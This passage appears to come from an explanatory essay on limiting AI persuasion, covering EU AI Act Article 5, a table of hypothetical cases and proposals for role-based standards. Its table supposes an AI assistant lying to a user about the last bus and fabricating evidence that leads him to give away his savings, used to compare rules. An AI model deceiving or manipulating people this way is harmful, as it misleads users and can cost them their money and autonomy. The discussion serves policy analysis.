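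Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or particular social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only when the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban.

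Rules about means, limits on changes in values and Article 5 can all disagree:

| What the AI does | Company rules on means | Strict limit on changes in values | Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about the last bus so that Bob comes home early | Forbid | Allows | Allows |
| Gives Alice an honest, balanced reading list that changes her religion | Allow | Forbids | Allows |
| Openly nudges Diana until she becomes a keen runner | Allow | Forbids | Allows |
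| Fabricates evidence that converts Bob and leads him to give away his savings | Forbid | Forbids | Forbids |

The lie about the bus barely affects Bob, but most people would still object to an assistant that told it. The reading list may change Alice more than any conspiracy theory changes Bob, yet many people would defend her right to it. Applying both kinds of limit forbids all four actions. Article 5 comes closer to forbidding only what fails both tests, which allows education but also much deceit that looks harmless.

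Rules on how an AI may influence people probably also indirectly reduce how much it influences them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that part of chatbots' persuasive power comes at the expense of accuracy, so chatbots might lose that part if a developer enforced accuracy. The rest would come from good arguments, and a system that can produce good arguments for millions of people could still change many of their values.

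Tan and colleagues suggest drawing rules from another source, the AI's social role. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate standards appropriate to that role, and the AI would be aligned with them. A personal trainer's role includes encouraging reluctant clients, while a news service's role doesn't include turning people into conspiracy theorists. These standards give the usual answer for both Diana and Bob, and developers could turn them into fairly specific limits. This is harder for a general assistant, which may be both Diana's trainer and Bob's source of news.
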